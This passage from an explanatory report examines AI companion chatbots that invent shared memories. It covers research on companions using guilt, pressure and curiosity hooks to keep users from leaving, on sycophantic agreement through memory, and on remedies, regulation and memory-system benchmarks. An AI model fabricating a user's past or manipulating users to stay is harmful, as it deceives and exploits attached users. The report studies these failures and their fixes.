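| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure ("You're just going to leave?") | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
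| Neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Another 3.2% of the manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, and some replies used more than one tactic. The headline figure of "up to 14x" more engagement comes from the hook, after which people sent 3.60 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a neutral goodbye. The ratio is large largely because that baseline is so low. In absolute terms, the effect is a few messages and about a minute and a half.

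Curiosity explained the effect of the hook, while anger explained some of the extra messages after the other lines, as people told the companion off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. The hook also did the least damage to the company, since people who read it were no more inclined to quit than those who read a neutral reply. A company that looked only at these numbers would choose the hook, because users are least likely to resent it.

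None of the six tactics relied on a false shared history. The closest was the neglect line, which in full begins "I exist solely for you, remember?" The word "remember" implies that the user already knew this. But the test was very unlikely to turn up an invented past, because the researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations to keep earlier chats from influencing the replies. After four exchanges, there was almost no history to get wrong. A companion with two years of memory entries has far more history to appeal to.

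The experiments also do not show how much a long relationship would add. The hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, but neither is long enough to build a sense of obligation. De Freitas and colleagues think guilt might work better on people who are attached to their companion. They leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions, from training or from neither, and whether the designers know how common it is. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires intent would want to know both.

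### Whether an invented past pays

None of these experiments compared a companion that invents memories with one that doesn't, so they can't show whether false recollections make people stay longer, reveal more or spend more. The available evidence comes from interviews and from the design of the apps.

Like the users in earlier interviews, one of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt closer to a companion that remembered small details she had told it. Nobody in the study described a false detail having the same effect.

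The account that most suggests a link between invented intimacy and spending comes from an autistic participant whose companion claimed that it was autistic too and that its family had disliked it for this. He said they could relate to each other because of that, and that the $40 he paid was worth it. However, the companion invented a life story rather than a memory of something they did together, and he valued the help he got with his mental health.

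Another participant's companion would angrily block her after an argument. Winning him back used up her daily free messages, and then she had to pay. A companion could start such an argument over something that never happened. In a different participant's role-play, the companion kept accusing her of being unfaithful because a male student was sitting next to her. No published case shows an invented betrayal leading to a payment, but existing features could produce one.

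In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues went through Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi step by step, before and after paying. Paradot told the user that it was creating memories, but anyone who clicked to see them got an offer to upgrade. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the companion supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and some entries seemed designed to steer the user towards particular subjects and more personal disclosure. Three of the apps divide the relationship into levels and offer rewards, such as greater "intimacy", for reaching the next one.

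These features show that companies have found ways to make money from a sense of shared history, but not that the history has to be false. An invented memory would be profitable mainly when users didn't notice it. Once they did, it might even hurt the business, since some of Danisan's interviewees told their chatbot less after it got things wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on manipulation generally. Researchers have a limited understanding of how AI manipulation works, and it is unclear whether AI systems are as good at instilling false beliefs as true ones. Realistic experiments are also hard to run ethically. A direct test would have to plant false memories in the companions of people attached to them, then track what those people spend.

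### How companies advertise memory

Companies used to sell memory as a convenience. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces how their language changed. In February 2024, OpenAI said that memory "saves you from having to repeat information". In April 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that the company's Copilot assistant "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Six days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of systems that "get to know you over your life". By the end of that month, Meta was advertising an app "built to get to know you".

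Gaertner objects that only a friend can know you, and a friend forgets, misremembers and checks in, whereas these products keep a log. But the log can also be wrong. The tests of memory systems show that it can record plans as events and include things that only the assistant said. The advertising does harm if it persuades Mara that a product that knows "who you are" must be right about a phone call she can't recall.

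Most of these slogans are too vague to be false. In April 2025, OpenAI told users only that ChatGPT "now remembers more of your past chats", a modest claim that is probably true. Some dedicated apps claim more. Rauh and colleagues rated several claims about what companions can do as misleading, including claims of "infinite" memory. They attribute these misleading claims to Linky, Nomi and Replika, but don't say which of them promised infinite memory.

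The companies are more cautious in their less visible documents, though seldom frank. Replika asks users to upvote correct recollections, which implies that some are wrong, but the company never says in the help pages described earlier that the companion may describe events that didn't happen.

Rauh and colleagues found clauses in all five apps' terms of service implying that users alone are responsible for how the service works, including what the model writes and their own safety. So a company advertises a companion that remembers the user's life, but its terms make the user responsible for whatever the companion claims to remember.

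### What the law covers

No major rule on AI companions appears to mention false claims about past conversations. Several cover something close to them.

California's SB 243, as enacted in October 2025, deals specifically with companion chatbots. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was, and they must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They have further duties towards minors, including reminding them to take breaks. Disclosure would have given Small no new information, because she knew all along that she was talking to ChatGPT. A companion that says it is an AI and then recalls a phone call that never happened would break none of these rules.

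The draft rules on human-like AI that China's internet regulator wrote in December 2025 come closer to covering invented intimacy. They would forbid providers from using misleading information or emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions, and would require companionship services to let users leave without obstruction. An invented promise that kept Mara from deleting her account could fall under both provisions, but the invented trip to Lisbon would probably not fall under either, because the companion doesn't use it to ask anything of her.

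The EU's AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if they have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The dispute over intent applies to this wording too, because "purposefully" suggests that intent is required, while "or the effect" suggests that results are enough. Rauh and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the dark patterns in companion apps qualify. De Freitas and colleagues think that manipulative farewells fit the Act's description, but a minute and a half of extra chat does not amount to significant harm. Small's two months would be stronger evidence of harm but weaker evidence of purpose.

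Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, may be the most useful of the four for an ordinary false recollection, because its accuracy rules apply regardless of intent or harm. Companies must keep personal data accurate, take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors, and correct them when the person asks. "Mara phoned from Lisbon one night" is a false statement about an identifiable person, stored in a company's database.

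The right to correct personal data also has limits. Under the law, whether data is accurate depends on its purpose, so a company could argue that its companion's stories are entertainment, though that would be hard to reconcile with advertising them as memory. Correcting a stored entry also doesn't prevent the model from making up a story on the spot. Users also need to know their rights, and Rauh and colleagues found that Linky and Nomi did not provide the information about those rights that the GDPR requires. Both also reserved the right to use data for "any purpose". Italy's regulator has fined Replika's maker €5 million for similar transparency failings, but not for anything the companion remembered wrongly.

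Consumer law fits the advertising better than any of these. Chen and Hiniker cite the case of Match Group, which runs dating sites and sent people teasers saying that someone liked them, to get them to come back or subscribe. The US Federal Trade Commission sued over these "fake love" notices, and Match Group is now under a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and makes it easier to cancel. A companion that brings up an invented night in Lisbon just as Mara is about to cancel would be doing something similar, but in a private chat and in words written only for her. A regulator would be unlikely to hear of it unless she recognised the story as false and kept a copy.

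## Ways to prevent false recollections, and how well they work

Researchers have proposed ways to prevent false recollections at every stage of memory use, from writing memory entries to wording the reply. They have tested the methods for writing entries most thoroughly, but nearly always on simulated chats with general assistants. Hardly anyone has tested any of these methods on a companion with a persona and an affectionate user.

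### Holding plans back until the user confirms them

AgentMemGate, the filter that Sharma and colleagues built, treats a plan as a fact that isn't true yet. It works like this:

1. A model extracts a fact from the user's message.
2. Another model call looks for a matching slot in the user's profile. If there is none, the software drops the fact.
3. A classifier reads the original words and decides whether they report a plan, a completed event, a correction or something else.
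4. A plan goes into a waiting area, with one written condition that would confirm it and another that would cancel it. Everything else goes straight into the profile.
5. A checker compares each later message with those conditions. The software then stores the plan as a fact, discards it or keeps waiting.

The table shows the share of plans that never came true but that the system stored as current facts.

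| Test | Extraction instructions | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core test, while the plan was open (40 plans) | Literal | 87.5% | 0% |
| Core test, while the plan was open (40 plans) | Cautious | 2.5% | 0% |
| Harder test, at the end of the conversation (88 plans) | Literal | 23.9% | 3.4% |
| Harder test, at the end of the conversation (88 plans) | Cautious | 10.2% | 5.7% |

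Zero in only 40 plans is compatible with a true rate of nearly 9%. Still, the filter clearly works when a plan reaches it. With the literal instructions, it also raised the share of correct answers about the user's situation on the core test from 65% to 95%. It added 0.8 model calls per user message with those instructions and 0.4 with the cautious ones.

Cautious instructions perform almost as well on the core test, but their protection depends on how certain the user sounds. With these instructions, the extraction model stored no plans that the user had clearly hedged, but it stored more as the plans sounded more settled. A statement like "I'm off to Lisbon in June" gives the model little sign that the plan is uncertain.

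Many plans never reach the filter. On the harder test, only 55% of plans entered the waiting area under the literal instructions and 33% under the cautious ones. In one case, the extraction model recorded "might try the black messenger with the wide strap" as an interest in bags. The profile had a slot for the user's main work bag, but the software failed to match the recorded interest to that slot.

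The filter can also miss a plan that came true. When users mentioned only in passing that they were now doing what they had planned, the system answered 13 of 20 questions correctly with the filter and 19 without it. The unfiltered system did better because it had stored the plans too early and they happened to come true.

The filter could also make a companion lose track of a user's plans. It suits facts that have one current value, such as a home city or an employer. The software would probably have no slot for a trip to Lisbon and would drop it. The companion would then never claim that Mara went, but it would also forget that she had hoped to go. Even a plan in the waiting area stays hidden from the model that writes the replies, and Sharma and colleagues did not test whether this harms answers about plans. Friends often ask about each other's plans, so the loss could be serious.

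Sharma and colleagues also tried storing each plan with a label and hiding it when answering questions about current facts. On the harder test, this exposed only 4 of 88 plans as facts, about as few as the filter did. But 85% to 90% of the labelled plans stayed unresolved. A companion might do best with a variant they did not test, in which the reply model can see the labelled plan and ask Mara whether she ever got to Lisbon.

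### Stricter rules for what counts as a memory

Good extraction rules can cover more than plans. Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DyadMem*, a benchmark of simulated long-term conversations, give detailed rules for deciding what to record. Several bear directly on false recollections:

- "Plans to" must never become "has done", and a suspicion must stay a suspicion.
- An assistant's guess or paraphrase does not count as the user's statement unless the user clearly confirms it.
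- A question is not evidence for what it presupposes. If a user asks whether the assistant remembers something, the entry may record only that they asked.
- Jokes and exaggerations are not facts, so "my boss is a vampire" says nothing about the boss's diet.
- Nothing from a later message may fill in an earlier entry.

Lasting facts must also meet four conditions: the user stated them explicitly, they concern the right person, they will be useful later, and they are hard to recover from another source. Single events are exempt, which is a weakness here because an invented shared memory is usually a single event.

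The rule on questions would keep Mara's "Remember that night we talked until it got light?" from being stored as a memory of a real event. The rule on confirmation is weaker, because if she answers the story about the phone call with "you were so kind that night", a model could reasonably treat that as clear confirmation.

Tao and colleagues wrote these rules to produce the benchmark's reference entries, not to prevent false memories, so nobody has measured how many they would prevent. Such a standard seems hard to follow. On average, 16 open-weight models captured only 15% of the reference entries, and 54% of the entries they wrote matched one, though an entry without a match isn't necessarily false.

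### Sorting and checking entries

Some errors arise when a single event blends into a general fact. *MemGuard* describes a system that stores lasting facts, events and rules of behaviour separately. For each question, it estimates which kinds of memory are relevant and searches mainly those. On HaluMem, 89.5% of its entries were accurate, compared with 61.9% for the best of the original systems. The choice of model may explain part of this lead, because accuracy was 74.5% when the researchers ran a fifth of the test with GPT-4o, which the original systems had used.

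The separation also seems to help with abstention. On LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, the system scored 89.5% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 68.8% for the rival A-Mem. With GPT-4.1-mini, the scores were closer, at 75.1% and 64.4%.

However, the system takes 17.8 seconds to write ten entries, while MemOS takes about 0.2. A companion could do this in the background, so the user might not notice the delay, but the company would pay for the extra computing. The system also improved the entries more than it improved the answers. Its wrong-answer rate on HaluMem was 16.3%, lower than for five of the six original systems but slightly higher than MemOS's 15.2%. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not control what the model does with the entries it receives. The main results also leave out False Memory Resistance, so they don't show how well the system keeps out things the assistant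 made up. Sorting entries by type would do little to help in the Lisbon example, since a planned trip and a completed one would probably both go into the store for events.

A more direct approach is to check each entry against its source. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) has a model rate how strongly the source supports a proposed entry, from 0 to 1. It repeats the rating five times and stores the entry only if the average is at least 0.7. This takes about a third of a second per entry.

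The three tests of the method used equal numbers of true and false facts. One used synthetic texts, and the other two used existing sets of long conversations, LoCoMo and Multi-Session Chat (MSC), with false details added. The last column in the table below is calculated from the two before it.

| Test | False share of stored facts | True facts stored | False facts stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts | 1.2% | 100% | about 1% |
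| LoCoMo | 34.1% | 58% | about 30% |
| MSC | 36.7% | 93% | about 54% |

The check helps everywhere, since half of the stored facts would be false without it. But with Qwen2.5-32B, it also rejected 42% of the true facts on LoCoMo, mostly because speakers had only implied them or had spread them over many messages. On MSC, it accepted more than half of the false facts, even though the researchers had put the correct versions into memory beforehand. With Gemma 4, the share of stored facts that were false fell to 18.9% on LoCoMo and 26.9% on MSC.

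### Why asking five times can miss a plausible falsehood

Each rating combines how well the source supports the entry, any consistent misjudgement by the model, and some random variation. Averaging five ratings reduces the random variation but not the misjudgement, because the same model reads the same text every time. A plausible but false entry might receive 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.84, so the software stores the entry.

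Zhang and Li's results fit this explanation. On the synthetic texts, asking ten times instead of once raised the share of stored facts that were true by only one or two percentage points with two models and hardly at all with two others. Zhang and Li describe consistency as a proxy for correctness and recommend the method for documents and software output over open-ended conversation, which is most of the material a companion has.

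Mara's phone call is an even harder case. The chat log contains the companion's own account of the call, so an entry about the call is consistent with the log and would pass even a perfect consistency check. The software would instead need to check whether Mara mentioned the call before the companion did.

### Keeping the original words and their source

There is good evidence for keeping the original messages rather than only notes on them. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer to a moral question and adopted the user's mistaken view 5.7% of the time when it read the whole earlier chat, and 41.2% of the time when it read notes on the same chat from Mem0, a memory tool. The chats were short, so the advantage of reading the whole chat might shrink over months of conversation.

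Rewriting stored notes is also risky. *BioMem* (2026) examined notes that a memory system made from medical records. About 10% of the notes that were never rewritten contained unsupported content, compared with 80% of those rewritten at least five times. Notes that are rewritten often may be harder to get right in the first place, and some later returned to a version the record supported. But a system that rewrites from the original source each time would at least not build on its own mistakes.

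It also seems better to write memory entries after short stretches of chat. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) joined neighbouring sessions from LongMemEval until they were more than eight times as long. In two cases the researchers describe in detail, Mem0 and another system, MemU, stored fewer entries as the sessions grew and gradually lost the evidence needed for the answer. An evening's chat with a companion can easily be that long.

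A link to the source is less useful when the source is incomplete. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, models that received only part of a source confidently inferred an answer from it, unless the note was marked as incomplete. Many memories also have no single source. Of 100 sampled general chats, only about 22% contained a compact passage that could serve as a source. Mara's remark about Lisbon is such a passage, but an entry saying that she finds her sister difficult might be based on dozens of complaints.

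A full record of provenance includes more than a link to the source. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a design that stores raw conversation separately from the notes a model derives from it, and confirmed facts separately from inferences. The structure of the store enforces this separation, so it doesn't depend on a model following instructions. In such a design, the entry about the phone call would include the companion's name, a November date and a link to the companion's message.

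A source label alone doesn't keep a false entry out of memory. According to *Agent Zero Memory*, Supermemory keeps the source text with each memory but still stored 48% of the fabrications planted in HaluMem. The reply model may also ignore the label. In Kwon's tests with office permissions, models trusted a confident sentence about equally whether it had no source, a named source or a forged official one. Kwon concludes that no single memory should be enough to act on and that only an independent second source restores the model's ability to tell true from false.

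The software should therefore act on the label before the model sees the entry. For example, it could withhold any claim about the user's life that only the companion has made. That would block the claim about the phone call, but it would also block correct inferences that the user had never stated.

### Returning nothing when no entry fits

A minimum similarity score would not have kept the night train to Prague out of the story about Vienna. The software has to judge an entry's content as well as its similarity.

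*What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) proposes a separate step to decide how a reply may use each retrieved memory. A model first labels the memory by its subject, how certain it is and what period it applies to, taking into account whether the user wants a fact, advice or support. Ordinary code then makes the decision from these labels, and removes any memory the reply may not use before the reply model reads it. In Mara's case, a good labelling model would label the Prague entry as being about another city and another relative.

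*Memadapter* (2026) has a model write a card for each memory, listing what the memory can and can't support in different situations. The card for a memory of a trip to Prague might say that it supports claims about that trip only.

Both methods need extra model calls, and strict filtering can remove entries that the companion needs. In *BioMem*'s conversational tests, one system answered perfectly 89% of the time when its search found all the relevant memories, but about 5% of the time when it found none. An empty search doesn't reliably prevent false recollections either, since most models in OP-Bench went along with false memories fairly often even when they had no memory entries.

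### Repairs for excessive agreement

Bensal and colleagues (June 2026) tried three fixes for Mem0, the most agreeable of the memory systems they tested. The first added a warning that memories might contain opinions or misconceptions. The second extracted memories from the assistant's messages as well as the user's. The third replaced separate entries with summaries of the conversation that noted who said what.

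The table shows how often a model switched to the user's mistaken view on questions it could answer correctly without memory, and how well each version scored on a separate recall test.

| Version | Switched, moral questions | Switched, science questions | Correct on recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning added | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
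| Summaries | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best and did not harm recall. But the summaries tested had no way to reconcile new information with old, so Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as the history grows, which can continue for years with a companion.

Including the assistant's messages helps because they often correct a user's mistake. The researchers did this crudely, by relabelling every message as the user's, so the system recorded the misconception and its correction as one muddled opinion of the user's. In a companion, the same relabelling would record the invented phone call as something Mara had said. A companion should keep both sides of the conversation and label each message with the correct speaker, which Bensal and colleagues recommend but did not test.

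They measured mistaken beliefs about morals, medicine and science, not false recollections. The two are related, since a companion that agrees too readily will also agree that a made-up night took place. The size of the improvement may differ for false recollections.

### Teaching the companion to decline

The simplest remedy at the reply stage is to instruct the model to answer only from retrieved memories. *REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant for personal memories, does this, and also instructs its model to say that the memory is not available if the retrieved entries do not contain the answer, and not to invent personal details. Stern and Nadel's agent, with a similar instruction, declined to answer 95% of questions about things the user had never mentioned. Training could make models decline such questions by default. The low guessing rates of Google's recent models suggest this is feasible,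 though those rates come from questions about the world, not about shared history.

Declining to answer has a drawback when the user did mention the thing. In *DyadMem*, every question had an answer in the conversations, but models refused to answer between 9% and 60% of them when they had to rely on their own notes. Some of those refusals were honest, because the models had failed to write the fact down. But the scoring rewarded guessing, so a developer who looked only at correct answers would have picked the model more inclined to guess. Qwen3-4B beat the generally stronger Qwen3.5-9B by 43.6% to 38.1%, partly because it refused less often. When an answer counted only if the retrieved memories supported it, Qwen3.5-9B led by 34.2% to 31.7%.

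### Reconsider

Guo and colleagues (October 2026) designed a longer instruction specifically for companions. They based it on their interviews with 14 users. It is called Reconsider, and it has the model put five checks to each memory before using it:

- **Validity:** whose information is this, how old is it, and does it still hold?
- **Permission:** has the user allowed this use?
- **Value:** would the reply be worse without it?
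- **Timing:** is there a reason to bring it up now?
- **Scope:** does the memory support everything the reply would claim?

The model then ignores the memory, lets it shape the reply without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. The checks on validity and scope are the most relevant to false recollections. They forbid the model from guessing names or story branches, or from inferring places, habits or motives from a single event.

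The researchers wrote 80 scenarios and had five models answer each one twice, once with Reconsider and once with a short ordinary instruction. Two AI judges compared the 400 pairs of replies blind. GPT-6 Pro chose the Reconsider reply in 36.5% of pairs and the ordinary one in 21.3%, a lead of 15 points for Reconsider. Fable 5.1 chose Reconsider in 50.8% and the ordinary version in 28.0%, a lead of 23 points. The rest were ties.

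The gains were clearest for DeepSeek and Gemini. For GPT, one judge found a loss of 6 points and the other a gain of 17.5. The results for Claude were inconclusive. The judges agreed on only 220 of the 400 pairs.

Much of Reconsider's gain may come from its general advice on conversation rather than its memory rules. Guo and colleagues also compared it with a version without the memory rules. For DeepSeek, the full version won by about 10 points according to both judges, compared with 41 and 35 points against the short instruction.

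These figures also do not show that Reconsider reduces false recollections. The ordinary instruction already told the models not to invent history, and the judges chose the better reply without counting inventions. The researchers have not tested Reconsider with users, though they plan to have experienced companion users rate all 400 pairs. The model still sees every memory, including those it is supposed to ignore. Guo and colleagues note that actually blocking those memories would require a separate step that removes them, as *What to Admit and How to Present* proposes.

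### Would constant hedging ruin the relationship?

A companion that prefaced every memory with "according to my records" would be unpleasant to talk to, and the interviews offer some support for this objection. One user praised a companion for asking, "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" The question mentioned a shared activity without announcing that the companion remembered it. Another user liked a character who silently repeated a familiar gesture. Users also complained when a companion failed to use something they had deliberately told it.

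One of the published replies shows how caution can leave out useful information. A user who was sleeping badly mentioned "that thing" without saying what it was. The record contained two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. With Reconsider, Grok mentioned neither and replied that it couldn't tell which event the user meant and wouldn't guess. Both judges preferred the ordinary version, which named the two events and asked which one the user meant.

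But a companion needs to express doubt only when the record doesn't support what it is about to say, which is rare because few messages in a real relationship depend on the distant past. Replies written with Reconsider were 21% shorter on average, so the checks did not fill them with disclaimers. A companion could answer Mara's question about Vienna warmly, specifically and truthfully by saying, "I don't think you've told me about Vienna! I know about the night train to Prague. What was it like with your mum?"

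The objection is stronger for people who want a fictional partner with a past, because each reminder that the past is fictional interrupts the story. A role-play setting would probably suit them better than a general rule, as long as the software labels the resulting memories as fiction. Guo and colleagues drew eight themes from the interviews, but none covers whether users prefer an honest "I don't know" to a pleasant invention.

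### What users can see and correct

Several interviewees wanted to inspect, change or delete what a companion had stored. One wanted to mark entries as wrong or outdated. Another preferred the companion to ask before using a memory, and thought it should remember a passing mood for a week at most. Guo and colleagues suggest separate permissions for keeping information, letting it influence replies and mentioning it. They also warn that asking permission can itself be an unwelcome reminder, so the question should not reveal the memory.

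A visible list of memories helps only if users can tell which entries are wrong. "Mara phoned from Lisbon one night" looks as credible in a list as in a chat. A link from each entry to the original message would let her check it in seconds. The model that judged ChatGPT's memories for Dash and colleagues quoted the relevant passage for each decision. A company could run the same check on its own entries and show users the quotation. Replika would have to let users see more than four months of chat for such links to keep working.

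Corrections in conversation can be effective too. When the simulated users in Bensal and colleagues' tests accepted that they had been wrong, Mem0 led the model back to their old view 6.9% of the time, down from 42.1%. The software also needs to distinguish a value that has changed from one that was never true, as Sharma and colleagues' profile does. If Mara says she never phoned, the entry should be marked as never true, or the companion may go on treating the call as something that happened.

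When a companion admits an error, it should say what the record shows and then repair the entry. An apology alone leaves the false memory in the store, where a later search can retrieve it. Leaving the repair to the model is risky because around 80% of the deletions that models proposed in *DyadMem* were wrong. A companion that tried to remove the phone call might delete Mara's wish to see the trams instead, so it should show her any entry before deleting it. No published test has measured whether admitting an error this way restores a user's trust.

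### Mara's errors and the remedies

Nobody has combined these remedies in a companion, so the table below is a judgement based on how each one works.

| Error | What would probably have caught it | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| In March, "might visit" becomes "is going" | Holding plans back, or storing them with a label and the original words | The software finds no slot for a trip and forgets the plan altogether |
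| In July, "is going" becomes "visited" | Rewriting from Mara's own message, with the rule that a plan never becomes an event | The rewriting model drops "might" again |
| In November, the companion invents the phone call | An instruction to mention only what a message or entry supports | The persona and a long, affectionate chat outweigh the instruction |
| The phone call enters memory | Recording the speaker, and withholding claims that only the companion has made | Mara's "you were so kind that night" counts as confirmation |
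| Prague and Lisbon merge into a story about Vienna | A separate check of each retrieved entry against the question | The check accepts any entry about travel with family |
| The companion describes a night of talking until dawn | An instruction to decline when the search finds nothing | The companion goes along with the question anyway |

Five rounds of consistency checks might have caught the change from "might visit" to "is going", because Mara's own words contradict it, but they would not have flagged the entry about the phone call. A link from that entry to its source would have helped more. In December, Mara could have followed the link and found that the source was a message from the companion rather than one of her own.
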